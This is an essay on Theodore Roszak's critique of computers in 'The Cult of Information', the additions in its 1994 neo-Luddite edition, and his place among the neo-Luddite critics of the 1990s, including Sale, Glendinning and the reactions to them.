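# Theodore Roszak's 1994 edition of The Cult of Information and his neo-Luddism

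## The book Roszak revised: his case against the computer in 1986

*The Cult of Information*, by the American historian Theodore Roszak (1933–2011), is a critique of computers and, above all, of the beliefs people hold about them. Pantheon Books published it in 1986 with the subtitle "The Folklore of Computers and the True Art of Thinking". For the 1994 University of California Press edition, Roszak wrote a long new introduction and changed the subtitle to "A Neo-Luddite Treatise on High-Tech, Artificial Intelligence ...". Some critics of modern technology had called themselves neo-Luddites since 1990, though they differed over how much technology to reject.

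The original Luddites were English textile workers who broke machines between 1811 and 1816 in disputes over pay and jobs. Their name later became an insult for anyone who fears or dislikes new technology, and people still used it that way when Roszak's book first came out in 1986.

Roszak took his doctorate at Princeton and spent most of his career teaching history at California State University, Hayward. He made his name in 1969 with *The Making of a Counter Culture*, a sympathetic but critical study of the youth revolt of the 1960s. The book's target was the "technocracy". Richardson and Kramer (2025) explain in *The Social Critic Who Predicted Big Tech's Dark Turn* that he meant the corporate and technological regime that dominated industrial society. He thought the technocracy would remain even if capitalism and its profiteering ended. Computers entered his work in 1981 with a science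 fiction novel, *Bugs*. He later told Judith Drake that *The Cult of Information* was in many ways the nonfiction version of that novel. Their interview for the magazine *Aurora*, *The Computer Trap*, seems to date from shortly before the spring of 1988.

### From facts to master ideas

Roszak begins with the history of the word "information". He told Drake that within his own lifetime it had meant separate bundles of facts and figures that answered particular questions, and that it had little standing. Then Claude Shannon of Bell Laboratories and other engineers gave it a technical sense. In the book's account, quoted in the Wilson Quarterly's *Current Books* (1986), information became anything that a sender can code and pass through a channel to a receiver, "regardless of semantic content". This definition suits engineers, because a telephone line has to carry gossip and a declaration of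 war equally well, but it leaves out whether a message is true or worth having. Roszak complains that the everyday word took on the prestige of the technical one, until the public came to accept that processing information is the main thing minds do.

He used "the cult of information" to describe the resulting faith that more information, processed by computers, yields knowledge, good judgement and social progress. The preface, quoted on the *Kairos* review page *The Cult of Information*, compares the standing of the word "information" to that of relics of the True Cross in the Age of Faith.

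Roszak first argues against this by separating information from knowledge. Knowledge is more organised than information, as a theory is more organised than the scattered experimental results it makes sense of. In *The Cult of Information* (1986; second edition 1994), he borrows a distinction from the economist Fritz Machlup, who held that people acquire information by being told things but can acquire knowledge by thinking. Someone can therefore gain new knowledge without receiving new information.

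Roszak next argues that ideas come before facts, reversing the usual order. He treats a fact as the answer to a question, and nobody can ask the question until an idea has made some part of the world seem important. "The mind thinks with ideas, not with information", he writes. It forms ideas by generalising, which can mean finding a pattern in a mass of facts or, just as often, building one from very few. Information can illustrate an idea, or help to cast doubt on it if a rival idea is guiding the enquiry, but he insists that only another idea can overthrow it.

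Roszak places what he calls master ideas at the top. These are the large moral, religious and metaphysical teachings on which cultures rest. His standard example is that all men are created equal. Nobody arrived at that idea by research, and Roszak even says that master ideas are "based on no information whatever".

A computer stores data and manipulates it by formal procedures. Roszak rejects the data-processing model of the mind, in which thinking is the same activity and computers differ from people only in speed and capacity. He says that people start by choosing among all the things they might do with their lives. The mind, in his account, is "a spinner of projects", and it grasps situations as wholes more often than it works through them in sequence. A machine could therefore process any quantity of data without doing what people do when they think. This conclusion relies on seeing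 the computer as a follower of explicit rules, a description that fits the commercial programs of 1986 far better than what came later.

### A worked case: the Poor Law

Roszak's best illustration predates computers. In the 1830s the British government held a large inquiry into the Old Poor Law, the existing system of relief for the destitute. The commission included Utilitarians, followers of the philosopher Jeremy Bentham, who had a reputation for mastery of facts and figures. They presented their survey as neutral and professional.

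The commissioners gathered real information, documenting waste, inconsistency and incompetence at length, but a list of failings does not amount to a policy. According to *The Cult of Information*, they knew what to look for because they had decided from the outset to scrap the system. They had decided this because they already held the idea that poverty was a kind of criminal parasitism and that generous relief would corrupt the will to work. That idea rested on a dismal view of human nature that no survey had produced. The government took their advice and set up a cheaper, centralised system, with the workhouses that Charles Dickens put in his novels. Roszak concludes that policy determines the facts more often than it follows from them.

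By his principles, someone who started from the idea of human equality could have read the same records as evidence of need. If the commissioners had owned a computer, they could have totalled their columns faster, but it would not have led them to ask why they had drawn up those columns.

The case is good evidence that ideas select data. It is weaker evidence for the stronger claim that data cannot overturn ideas, because Roszak's own charge against the commissioners rests on information that later historians found about their intentions. A reviewer in Kirkus Reviews (1986) raised a related objection, questioning whether Roszak could really mean that master ideas rest on no information. The reviewer argued that one of his examples, "Man is a rational animal," came from the ancient philosopher Porphyry, who had drawn it from observation, and that another, "Jesus died for our sins," depends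 on information in a scriptural text. The second example is weak, since a text that records a belief need not be the evidence from which anyone derived it. Still, "no information whatever" looks like an overstatement. The objection does not refute the more modest claim that ideas determine which facts count, and Roszak's politics needs little more than that claim.

Roszak added that the Utilitarians never foresaw that there could be too much information, which he called data glut. He thought this excess was "a strategy of social control," whereas some computer enthusiasts treated it as a temporary imbalance that better systems would correct. In his account, governments and interest groups publish more figures than citizens can sort through, and while everyone argues over the statistics, they lose sight of questions of purpose and justice. His remedy was to judge information by its relevance,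 coherence and insight, and to shape it into issues on which people can make a choice. His model was the investigative reporter I. F. Stone, who threw out most of the available material to reach what mattered.

### Whom he blamed and what he feared

Roszak put much of the blame on people with something to sell. "We are talking about merchandise", he reminded Drake, and he said the industry would tell families they needed a computer for their recipes if that sold one. The German reviewer Steinberg (1987), in *Sammelrezension*, highlighted Roszak's account of how salesmen persuaded middle-class Americans to buy microcomputers for their homes, where most of the machines lay unused. Futurologists such as Alvin Toffler and John Naisbitt went further, suggesting that an information economy would make everyone prosperous. Roszak thought this confidence left suburban Americans indifferent to what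 became of older industries and farming.

Schools and universities troubled him most. American universities spent $1.3 billion pursuing "computer literacy" in 1984, according to the Wilson Quarterly. Roszak considered the skill short-lived at best, because each generation of machines was easier to use than the last. He told Drake that hands-on computing could wait until high school or college, and that starting education with it was a way of "killing thought at an early age". He also accused manufacturers of using free equipment and joint development contracts with universities to buy off the people who should have been their critics. Steinberg reports from the book that American industry had given countless computers to schools but none to libraries, although Roszak thought the public library was the natural home for computerised information services, if they had one.

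He criticized artificial intelligence researchers most harshly. He granted that their hypothesis, that information processing could produce the equivalent of a mind, was as sensible as anything in Plato or Descartes, but he objected to their habit of announcing it as a fact only a few years away. Kerri and Marcy's *Roszak Part 2* (2007), a student summary of the book, lists one of his examples, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky's 1970 forecast of a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Publishers Weekly's *Cult of Information* (1986) notes his further charge that heavy military and industrial funding had only exposed how little the field could do with real problems. The Strategic Defense Initiative, the Reagan administration's planned shield against nuclear missiles, especially alarmed him. He expected it to cost one or two trillion dollars and to depend centrally on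 AI, and he told Drake that promising such a system on so thin a record was "almost a criminal act".

In the chapter "In the Wrong Hands", Roszak applies these fears to politics, discussing surveillance, opinion polling, automated war and government by machine. Richardson and Kramer credit him with seeing early that large corporations were using the technology to watch and control people. On polling, he cited Richard Wirthlin, whose computer analyses Roszak believed had helped make Ronald Reagan president. He imagined a future in which pollsters ask the public about polls about polls until an election decides which poll was most accurate. His example of automated war, as Steinberg relays it, was Vietnam, where American forces had computers sort villages by stored data and mark for destruction those classed as hostile.

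The most ambitious trial of government by machine took place in Chile. President Salvador Allende brought in Stafford Beer, a British cybernetics expert, who worked from 1971 to 1973 on what he called a Liberty Machine, a computer model that would take in economic data as it arrived and help officials steer the economy. According to *The Cult of Information*, the network at its height covered 60 percent of the Chilean economy and could anticipate and break strikes. Beer suggested redefining liberty to mean that "competent information is free to act". The example is hard to square with a reading of Roszak as simply an enemy of big business, since an elected socialist government owned the system, but it fits what he wrote in 1969 about a technocracy that would survive the end of profit.

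Since these machines have no aims of their own, the harm comes from what their owners want and from everyone else's readiness to give way. Roszak feared that many people already believed computers were cleverer than they were and that they therefore had no right to judge them. He called this "a position of absolute deference" without precedent in the history of technology. His hero on the question of ownership was Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, who refused military research money and around 1950 warned the head of the United Auto Workers that automation would lead to factories without employees. Roszak was less hopeful about the hobbyists of the 1970s, who expected cheap home-built computers to bring a new Jeffersonian democracy, with equal access to information in place of equal shares of land. He called the idea that such computers would free their users "an attractive hope".

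### The first critics

John McCarthy, who had coined the term "artificial intelligence", was among the book's earliest readers. His *Review of his The Cult of Information* (1986) is a computer file dated 20 May 1986, and it contains notes and an unfinished draft rather than a considered verdict. In it he reminds himself to reread the part on computer literacy. McCarthy described himself as a "rabid" enthusiast for technological progress, capitalism and AI, but he agreed that the talk about personal computers and the information society contained much exaggeration. When a university president declared that the great university of the future would be the one with a great computer system, McCarthy wrote "Maybe so", but not with the facilities the president had described.

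McCarthy denied that any of this made a cult. A cult would need an organisation and a leader, and he saw "merely a bunch of fads", helped along by the usual advertising and some enthusiasts. This objection misreads the word, because Roszak meant veneration and never claimed that anyone had founded a sect. McCarthy's notes contain a better objection. He wondered whether this was a deep plot or natural overenthusiasm, remarked that the hucksters were running around in circles too, and could not see how even a president and Congress together could raise or lower the flood of information. This counts against the idea that data glut is a deliberate strategy. The Poor Law commissioners chose facts to suit a policy, which is different from overwhelming the public with facts, and it takes more evidence to show that someone did that on purpose.

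David Thornburg, an associate editor of the home-computing magazine *Compute!*, also disliked the wilder claims. But in *Speak Softly And Carry A Big RAM* he accused Roszak of condemning "an entire field for the excesses of a few". Thornburg argued that technology was neutral and that people had misused fountain pens too. His counterexample was Logo, a programming language with simple drawing commands, which he had used for years to explore natural patterns from cracks in drying mud to ferns. Because he could test a guess so easily, he asked questions he would not otherwise have dared to ask. This is probably the strongest reply to the fear that computers crowd out ideas, although Roszak was worried about seven-year-olds, and Thornburg was a curious adult who already had plenty of ideas.

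Roszak's answers to Drake address some of this. He conceded that a computer is the right tool for finding a telephone number or the cheapest flight from Toronto to New Orleans. He would probably have rejected the comparison with pens, because he thought a powerful industry was shaping how people used and thought about computers. Drake asked how computers could be a threat if they could do so little. Roszak replied that people might redesign the tasks of the mind until computers could do them. He said people in finance had already handed important decisions to rigid programs that worked from figures without any mature judgement of the economy, and he blamed these programs in part for the wild behaviour of the American stock market. He thought medicine might follow with expert systems, programs that compile the experience of many doctors into a procedure for diagnosis. On this view, people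 scale the job down to suit the machine and then tell one another that the result is adequate, though the machine never matches the mind.

The friendlier reviewers stressed that little of this was hostility to the computer. Steinberg complained that the German publisher had retitled the book *Der Verlust des Denkens* ("The Loss of Thinking") to attract readers who blame every misfortune on screens, and said Roszak had nothing in common with them. By contrast, the British publisher, the Lutterworth Press, told buyers in the synopsis on Blackwell's listing of *The Cult of Information* that Roszak was "no contemporary Luddite" and offered as proof that he had written the book on a word processor. This is proof only if a Luddite is someone who refuses to use machines, a definition Roszak disputed after he began calling himself one.

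## What the 1994 edition added

The University of California Press published the second edition in paperback in April 1994. Its main addition is the introduction, "In Defense of the Naked Mind". This must run to about thirty pages, since the Wellcome Collection's catalogue lists 48 preliminary pages, some of which hold the preface and a bibliography. The main text also seems to have grown, as it now has 267 pages and Publishers Weekly listed the whole first edition at 238, though new typesetting could explain part of the difference. The ninth chapter gained material on the internet.

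Roszak treated this edition as his update on the computer. In a later note to *From Satori to Silicon Valley* (1985), his essay on computers and the 1960s counterculture, he said he had made only small changes to its style. He referred readers to *The Cult of Information* for what had happened since Apple's first Macintosh.

Roszak also presented himself differently in the new subtitle. The old one described the book as a study of "the folklore of computers", and he had told Drake that he was no technician and wanted to write about the public image of computers, which science fiction had helped to form. In the 1994 subtitle he dropped the reference to folklore, mentioned artificial intelligence and called himself a neo-Luddite.

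### The preface and the new label

Roszak rules out machine-breaking in the preface. He writes that he does not start from "doctrinaire technophobia" and has a "healthy respect" for what computers can do, according to the *Kairos* review of *The Cult of Information*. He objects to inflated claims and to "morally questionable uses of computer power". He ends by calling the computer "a valuable public servant".

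The preface is probably older than the new subtitle, so this was probably not written to soften it. Like the preface, the British publisher's synopsis on Blackwell's listing of *The Cult of Information* mentions "morally questionable uses of computer power" and warns about blurring the line between minds and machines. The same synopsis assured buyers that Roszak was "no contemporary Luddite", which nobody would have written for an edition subtitled "A Neo-Luddite Treatise". The shared wording suggests that the copywriter took it from a preface already in the 1986 book, though Roszak could have revised the preface for 1994.

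If the preface does date from 1986, Roszak took the name neo-Luddite without withdrawing anything he had said in the computer's favour, and he evidently saw no contradiction in doing so. His view of the original Luddites helps to explain why. In *In Defense of the Living Earth*, he later described them as weavers who turned to sabotage only after the factory owners and Parliament had ignored their appeals. On that account, they objected to how owners used the machines, and someone who owns a word processor can share that objection.

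### Artificial intelligence without common sense

By 1994, AI researchers had had eight more years to build the thinking machines that Roszak had accused them of promising too soon. Gareth Southwell, a philosopher and illustrator who reviewed the neo-Luddite edition on LibraryThing, finds two complaints in the book, that enthusiasts overestimate how fast computers are improving and that they underrate human thought by treating people as poor machines.

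According to Southwell, Roszak based the first complaint on the gap between narrow skill and common sense. Specialised programs could beat chess grandmasters, but no computer knew enough to get out of the rain, and none came near the general intelligence of an infant. Chess has a small set of rules and an agreed way of winning, so a programmer can write down everything the machine needs. To come in out of the rain, a person has to know that rain makes people wet, that they usually dislike this, that a doorway will do as well as a house, and that none of this matters to someone who is already swimming, and nobody teaches a child these things as a list. Roszak had argued in 1986 that the mind grasps situations as wholes, and readers could see programs fail to do this when a task required common sense.

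This was a fair judgement of the machines of 1994. Chess programs had beaten individual grandmasters by then, but they could do nothing else, and the world champion, Garry Kasparov, did not lose a match to one until 1997. But Roszak's observations about chess and rain concerned what machines could not do yet, and they gave little reason to think that no later machine would manage both. He also argued that minds work with ideas and computers only with data. That is a much stronger claim, and the lack of common sense in the programs of the day supports it only modestly. Southwell, who wrote in 2017 or later and agreed with most of the book, thought that Roszak had in places underestimated how far computers might develop.

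Southwell also cites an example that must be new to this edition, because it dates from 1993. The British electricity grid still depended on an antiquated computer, and only one person understood its programming language. If that person had fallen ill or died, nobody else could have maintained the program. The example is useful to Roszak because it has nothing to do with machine intelligence. Unlike the rigid programs he had complained of to Drake, this one may have worked well, and the danger came from the people who had let their understanding of it lapse.

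### Finance and the classroom

The Strategic Defense Initiative, the military example that had most alarmed Roszak in 1986, was out of date by the 1994 edition because the Clinton administration had ended it in 1993. The University of California Press's summary of *The Cult of Information* lists international finance first among the new subjects and calls the computer's role there "disruptive". The new edition extends Roszak's earlier complaint about stock-market programs to computerized international finance, which the introduction calls "the Money Machine".

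Finance suits Roszak's case better than AI does in one respect. Trading programs could cause trouble without being clever, whereas a sceptic could always ask why anyone should fear AI when it failed at so much. The programs only needed enough money behind them and the speed to act on figures before anyone could ask whether the figures meant anything. It is harder to settle how much of the disruption came from the programs and how much from the people who chose to trade that way. Roszak, on his own principles, would put most of the blame on the traders and their employers.

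The publisher's summary also extends the idea of data glut from politics to work, where too much information may hinder productivity. This challenges the computer companies' promise of efficiency, because an office worker who spends the morning sorting irrelevant reports is less efficient than before. Economists could test the productivity claim, unlike much of what Roszak said about wisdom.

By 1994 Roszak's concern about schools had also shifted from "computer literacy", which he had attacked in 1986, to literacy in the ordinary sense. According to the publisher's summary, he argued that computer games and "edutainment", software that presents lessons as play, degrade literacy. The introduction's section on the subject runs "from Apple II to Metroid II". The Apple II was a home computer that many American schools bought, and Metroid II was a 1991 Nintendo game for a hand-held console.

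The preface gives a deeper reason for Roszak's concern with children. He feared that schools would teach them to see the computer as a model of their own minds, and that they would grow up "seriously hampered" in thinking through social and ethical questions, as quoted in the *Kairos* review of *The Cult of Information*. The charge against edutainment is about its effect on children's reading rather than their beliefs, so it needs different evidence, such as a comparison between children who used the software and similar children who did not. A game could teach a poor idea of thinking without affecting a child's reading, or affect reading without teaching that idea. Thornburg's experience with Logo doesn't answer the charge, since Logo gave its users a language to build things with, while edutainment mostly gave them activities to complete.

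### The network in the public library

The most surprising addition is Roszak's new hope, as the publisher describes it, that libraries, together with free access for citizens to the internet and the planned national data highway, could make the computer "a democratic and liberating force". Part of the ninth chapter covers the National Research and Education Network (NREN), a US government networking programme of the early 1990s.

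It was still undecided who would be allowed to use such a network. *NREN for All*, an essay from those years on the network and public libraries, mentions people who wanted to keep it for scientists working on "Grand Challenges", the large research problems that needed the most powerful computers. The essay uses the example of a girl with a school project on dinosaurs to raise the issue of whether her question is too trivial for the NREN, and who decides what use is acceptable. Even with the cables in place, she might be turned away because many people thought the internet was unsafe for children on their own.

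Roszak's enthusiasm follows fairly directly from his first edition, which had already favoured the public library as the place for such services. A library could offer computers as a public service, with nothing to sell, to people who could not afford their own. It therefore had a better chance than home-built computers of providing the equal access the hobbyists had hoped for.

A free internet connection adds to the data glut if citizens already have more figures than they can sort. The proposal therefore works only if the library also helps people judge what is relevant to a question they already have. Librarians had long done this with books, but it was much less clear whether they could do it for a network whose contents nobody had selected. *NREN for All* asks how a reader would know that information in a digital collection was authoritative or came from a legitimate source. It also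 asks how confidential a reader's searches would be. This touches Roszak's older fear of surveillance, since a record of what each citizen had looked up would have made free access much less liberating.

Roszak's reasoning implied that the network would go wrong if it passed to commercial owners, or if the government paid for the wires and neglected the librarians. In 1994 he was asking the government to give people more access to the internet, though he later lost much of his hope in it.

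### How reviewers received it

The new edition appeared with praise from two well-known critics of technology. Neil Postman, who wrote *Technopoly*, called it the best eye-opening book on computerised culture. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, called it "thoughtful, sensitive, and sane". Because publishers choose such endorsements, the praise is weak evidence of the general reception, but Weizenbaum's support shows that not all computer scientists opposed Roszak. Cobbs reviewed *The Cult of Information* for the *Journal of the American Society for Information Science* in 1996.

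The *Kairos* reviewer was sympathetic. Southwell was too, on the whole, and found the philosophy more durable than the examples, but objected to Roszak's portrayal of Francis Bacon, the English philosopher who urged scientists to collect observations on a large scale. Roszak presents Bacon as believing that enough data would solve any problem. Southwell replies that Bacon wanted the data to train induction, the drawing of general conclusions from particular cases, because people are too quick to reach conclusions without it.

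This is more than the minor point Southwell calls it. Roszak himself relies on induction when he describes how the mind forms ideas. Bacon would have advised the Poor Law commissioners, who had made up their minds in advance, to distrust their idea and look harder at the records. That is sensible advice, and it gives facts more power over ideas than Roszak usually allows.

In *The Informational Sublime*, Iliadis (2014) thought the book less philosophically deep than some other critiques of information but valuable as an early warning. He placed it near the start of the social construction of technology school, whose members hold that human choices shape what a technology becomes. One of their standard cases is the penny-farthing bicycle, which rich young men rode to show off their strength. The opposing view, technological determinism, is that technology drives society, as in the historian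 Lynn White's claim that the stirrup brought about feudalism.

The library proposal fits Iliadis's reading well, because Roszak expected the same network to serve citizens or exploit them depending on who ran it. The attack on edutainment fits less well, because he seems to blame the products themselves for their effects on children. Roszak was also more willing than the constructionists to judge what technologies mean. Iliadis cites the philosopher Langdon Winner's complaint that constructionists describe how some technologies succeed and others fail but pass no judgement on what it all means.

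## Roszak among the neo-Luddites of the 1990s

When Roszak put "neo-Luddite" in his subtitle in 1994, the name was four years old. Chellis Glendinning, a psychologist in New Mexico, had proposed it in *Notes toward a Neo-Luddite Manifesto* (1990), published in the magazine *Utne Reader*. She wrote the manifesto after studying people injured by pesticides, asbestos, radiation or contraceptive devices. She wanted to turn an insult into a name for anyone who questioned the belief that unbridled technology means progress.

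In 1993 the Foundation for Deep Ecology, an environmental group in San Francisco, brought a loose circle of these critics together. Glendinning recalled in *a book-blog mired in irony* that at the first meeting the farmer and essayist Wendell Berry bellowed "I am a Luddite!" and everyone laughed with relief. She lists Roszak first among eighteen people who belonged to the circle in those years, so he may well have picked up the name in her company.

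Roszak's second edition came out before the movement's most public moments. In January 1995 Kirkpatrick Sale, who had written a history of the 1960s student movement and several books praising small communities, took a sledgehammer to a computer on stage at an *Utne Reader* forum. Everyone knew this was "strictly performance", according to *The Luddites are Back* (Bauerlein, 1996). Sale's *Rebels Against the Future*, a history of the Luddites with lessons for the present, came out in May. In September the *Washington Post* published the manifesto of the Unabomber, Ted Kaczynski, who had killed three people with home-made bombs. The Second Luddite Congress met in Ohio in April 1996. In 1997 Sierra Club Books published *Turning Away from Technology*, which Stephanie Mills edited from transcripts of the circle's 1993 and 1994 conferences, according to the University of Michigan's *The Environmental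 Semester*. Roszak wrote the foreword, which is his fullest known statement of allegiance to the movement.

Sale defined the movement broadly. In a chapter of his book that Crow's Nest Distribution later circulated as a zine, *The Neo-Luddites*, he included Indian villagers who resisted dams, French farmers who protested against trade agreements and saboteurs of logging machinery. He named Roszak among the writers who had given such resistance their "learned support" since the 1980s. He also listed people who had openly called themselves Luddites, including Berry, the novelist Thomas Pynchon and Joseph Weizenbaum, who had praised Roszak's second edition. Roszak is not on that list, although he had put "neo-Luddite" on his title page a year earlier. Sale evidently considered him an ally and perhaps had not seen the new subtitle.

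### The 1997 foreword

Roszak begins by defending the original Luddites, whose critics, he says, have never tried to find out what they wanted. He thinks a living wage and some job security would have satisfied them, and that with a fair settlement they might even have welcomed steam power, because the new looms made cheap cotton, which improved people's health by giving them clean underwear. He suspects that his fellow neo-Luddites would be "sorely disappointed" in the men of 1811 if they met them.

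Historians give this picture a good deal of support. Eric Hobsbawm argued in "The Machine Breakers" (1952) that the Luddites wrecked machines, old and new, mainly to force concessions from employers, and he called the tactic "collective bargaining by riot". As Basney relates in *Questioning Progress*, Sale found no general conspiracy or common political programme among them, and most of them hoped that Parliament would help. They did perhaps £100,000 worth of damage, and the government spent about fifteen times as much suppressing them.

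Roszak is less reliable on the details. He writes that owners replaced weavers with power looms and knitting frames, but the stocking-makers of Nottinghamshire had worked on knitting frames for generations and broke them in disputes over pay and shoddy goods. The true story would have helped his case, because it shows that these men did not object to the machine itself. He also counts only one act of violence against a person, the killing of an owner, William Horsfall, whom Luddites shot in April 1812. But earlier that month a crowd of Luddites had exchanged gunfire with the defenders of another Yorkshire mill. Roszak says that "several" Luddites were hanged, but the authorities hanged seventeen men at York alone in January 1813.

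Glendinning and Sale both portray the Luddites as more radical than Roszak does. Glendinning says they defended an older worldview of guilds and villages against laissez-faire capitalism. Sale argues that they were fighting a new economy of unrestrained profit, not just the machinery. Roszak says they protested because they were hungry and anxious, and he denies that they started from philosophical principles. He seems closer to Hobsbawm here. His version also makes it easier to claim descent from the Luddites without giving up electricity.

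Roszak thinks neo-Luddites should ask for more than the Luddites did because they have two more centuries of evidence, above all about damage to the living world. He notes that some observers took the first smoke over the factory towns of the English Midlands for an exciting sign of progress. He puts most of the blame on scale. "Bigness", he writes, is the devil that lies in wait in every good thing people invent or sell. He argues that an invention may do only good while it is small, but where profit is the measure of progress, somebody will build it too big, and it will then turn on people like Frankenstein's monster.

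Profit pushes companies to grow, and the directors of a multinational can ignore the people they harm more easily than a mill owner who lived near them could. But Roszak's own example of socialist Chile's computer network shows that profit cannot be the only cause of bigness. Bigness also has uses that he overlooks. Researchers need large trials to find out whether an asthma drug is safe, and the data highway he wanted in public libraries was valuable largely because it would reach everyone.

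Roszak sums up the neo-Luddite programme as "scale down, slow down, decentralize, democratize". The slogan doesn't specify how far to go in each direction, and its parts can conflict. If a town votes for a large factory, someone who wants both to democratize and to scale down has to choose. Charles Siegel, who spoke at the Second Luddite Congress, offered seven questions to ask about any technology, which are easier to apply. They include whether it makes people passive and whether it intrudes on family life (Friends Journal, 1996).

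Roszak hardly discusses information in the foreword. He had defended the mind against a bad model of thinking in *The Cult of Information*, but here he defends the Earth. He calls neo-Luddites "the only biocentric political movement we have", meaning the only one that puts life as a whole at the centre of politics. This is an overstatement, because Greens had sat in the West German parliament from 1983. Roszak mentions computers only briefly, admiring the genius that built his word processor and worrying that growing dependence on such machines will "spell disaster". A reader could accept his argument about the mind and reject this one, though both include the political claim that engineers and the corporations behind them cannot be trusted to set their own limits.

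### Which machines must go, and whether collapse would come

Glendinning's first principle is that neo-Luddites are "not anti-technology", but she calls for dismantling six kinds of technology: nuclear, chemical, genetic engineering, electromagnetic, television and computer. She charges that making and using computers causes disease and death, and that computers strengthen central political power and remove people from direct experience of life. She wants to replace these technologies with ones that ordinary users help create and can understand, such as community solar, wind and water power.

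Roszak could hardly have lived by this list. He depended on asthma drugs, enjoyed good television when he could find it and wrote on a computer. He also thought computers could serve the public, which is hard to reconcile with a plan to dismantle them.

Sale stood closer to Glendinning. In a footnote to the chapter that Crow's Nest Distribution reprinted, he wrote that computers had two "fatal flaws": large corporations and bureaucracies used them to push the world ever faster towards inequality and environmental collapse, and computers came between people and nature more completely than any other technology. He thought it "quite insignificant" by comparison that some individuals found them useful. He sounded more flexible in a 1996 interview on the website of Culture Change, where he said that communities should choose their technologies democratically, after weighing the economic, social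 and environmental costs.

The disagreement is over whether a better owner can make a machine good. Jerry Mander, whose *Four Arguments for the Elimination of Television* influenced both Glendinning and Sale, held that technologies have built-in attributes, so that a nuclear power station would be dangerous, expensive and centralising even if saints ran it. Roszak agreed that technology is not neutral, but the wrongs he lists in the foreword are abuses of power by owners, who use machines to drive people off the land or out of a job, or to cheat them in the marketplace. By that standard, a computer can be acceptable in a public library but not on a trading floor. Mander has a good case about reactors, which need experts and guards under any government, but a weaker one about computers, which by the 1990s fitted on a desk and were used by different people for very different work.

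They also differed on whether industrial society would collapse. In a passage of *Rebels Against the Future* preserved by Elon University, Sale wrote that industrial civilisation seemed certain to crumble "within not more than a few decades" if resistance did not bring it down first. Glendinning thought the modern way of living led to the destruction of all life, but she foresaw a sustainable future if Western societies changed course. Roszak, who gave no date, wrote that the Earth's limits are probably "generously broad" but not infinite, and that the casualties might include the whole human species when nature restores the balance.

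In 1995 Kevin Kelly, the executive editor of the technology magazine *Wired*, bet Kirkpatrick Sale $1,000 that the world in 2020 would not be even close to a combination of currency collapse, war between rich and poor, and environmental disaster. Kelly (2021) recounts in *Concluding our 25-year Bet* that William Patrick, an editor who had worked with both men, ruled for Kelly on the last day of 2020. Patrick decided for Sale on the environment and gave him a slight edge on conflict, but the economy had come nowhere near collapse and Sale needed all three. Patrick called the result "a squeaker". The blog Rad Geek quotes an exchange from *Wired* in which Sale refused to accept that he had lost.

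The bet has no bearing on Roszak, who had forecast nothing for 2020. This is only partly to his credit, because a warning that nature will "eventually" correct people's excesses cannot turn out false in any particular year.

### The critics' case

*Wired* published two attacks on Sale in 1995. Jon Katz reviewed him under the headline "Return of the Luddites", and Elon University keeps a record of his closing argument. Katz conceded that the Earth seemed to be in peril, but said that as many people would argue that technology could save it as would argue that technology would destroy it. He called the notion that anyone could or would dismantle all the new machinery "the silliest kind of sophistry". Kelly opened his interview by asking Sale what the Luddites had accomplished other than "arson and a lot of vandalism". Sale replied that they had raised the question of what industrial culture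 meant and what it cost.

Kelly's better argument came later, when he explained why he thought he had won the bet. He expects technology to keep causing trouble, with most of the problems of the next 25 years coming from today's solutions, but he thinks people keep getting better at solving them. His example was Covid-19, which frightened him less than it might have because billions of people changed their behaviour and scientists had remedies within a year. *Rage Against the Machines*, a free-market critique published by Reason in 2001, cites the rise in average life expectancy from 30 to 66 over the twentieth century. It also cites the growth in motor vehicles from a few thousand to over 500 million as evidence that people want such things and that corporations do not have to force them on anyone.

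Katz's remark about dismantling counts against Glendinning, who proposed dismantling six large groups of technologies without explaining how it could happen. It mostly does not apply to Roszak. He wondered whether the absolutists among his friends were right, and whether the human species could be trusted with much beyond water wheels and windmills, but he did not adopt their programme.

The argument from benefits applies more directly to Roszak. He writes that true progress "never grows from machines" but from people's judgement and conscience, yet by his own account surgery saved his life and power looms could have made the poor healthier. He needed only to say that machines are not enough for progress. He has a better reply to the claim that people choose their technologies freely. Customers may have been glad to buy cheap cloth, but the weavers who lost their livelihoods had no say in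 the adoption of the power loom.

The movement's association with the Unabomber created a different problem, because it made the old picture of the Luddite as a violent crank much harder to dispel. In *Die, Computer, Die!*, a *New York* magazine article of July 1995, Kelly told Ickes that the bomber sounded a lot like Sale. Sale strengthened this association that September when he wrote in *The Nation* that Kaczynski's essay was badly argued but that the two of them shared "a great many views". Bauerlein thought Kaczynski could have taken some of his points from any of a dozen or so writers, including Roszak. This does not count against Roszak's arguments, since a murderer and a peaceful historian may hold the same opinion of industry.

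Police arrested Kaczynski a few days before the Second Luddite Congress opened in a Quaker meeting house in Barnesville, Ohio. About 350 people came. They used no microphones and took no photographs, and an artist drew the speakers in pen and ink. In their summary statements, they respected the concerns of the original Luddites but rejected the Luddites' violence, and said that destroying property was not the most effective way to bring about change. They recommended giving up television, driving less and supporting local libraries. Roszak would have agreed about the libraries, although they had books in mind and he also wanted computers there.

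### The conflicted middle

Sale gave the keynote address in Barnesville, and the audience then questioned him closely about which machines he had used to write and publish his books. Glenn (1996), in *Beardless in Barnesville*, concluded that "fear of hypocrisy" was the one thing uniting everyone in the building. The delegates had reason to fear it, since most had driven there and some ran websites, according to E Magazine's *Plain and Simple*. Ickes had already visited Sale at home in Greenwich Village and asked why a man who considered the Brooklyn Bridge a needless technology owned a telephone answering machine. "What difference does it make?" Sale answered. He objected to computerised systems that other people had imposed without asking.

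In his book, Sale called neo-Luddites' use of high technology "a contradiction and a compromise", justified only by the urgency of their message. He took the problem seriously because he believed that every use of a computer embeds the values of the society that made it more deeply in the user. Berry tried to avoid the compromise by farming with horses and writing in pencil by daylight, though his wife typed his manuscripts and his publishers put them through computers. Scott Savage, the Quaker who organised the congress, asked people to judge one another by the direction they were moving in, not by how far they had got.

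In 1990, Glendinning rejected the common defense that people couldn't live without their word processors. She called this personal view "dangerously limited" because it ignores the workers poisoned by toxic chemicals in electronics plants and the corporations that gain power from databases nobody else can see.

Roszak's answer differs from all of these, because he does not treat his use of technology as a lapse. He places himself in "the conflicted middle", among the people who flew to the neo-Luddite conferences on a 747, wrote their critiques on word processors and kept in touch by e-mail. A new surgical procedure had saved his life, another medical advance had saved his wife's, and without his asthma drugs he would probably stop breathing the next day. He also admits that he enjoys films, electricity and modern science, which he calls the most enthralling intellectual adventure of the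 age. He concludes that a neo-Luddite can make this many compromises, because "wisdom in these matters lies precisely in the conflict". In his view, a person who feels both the achievement and the damage of technology sees more of human nature than one who feels only one.

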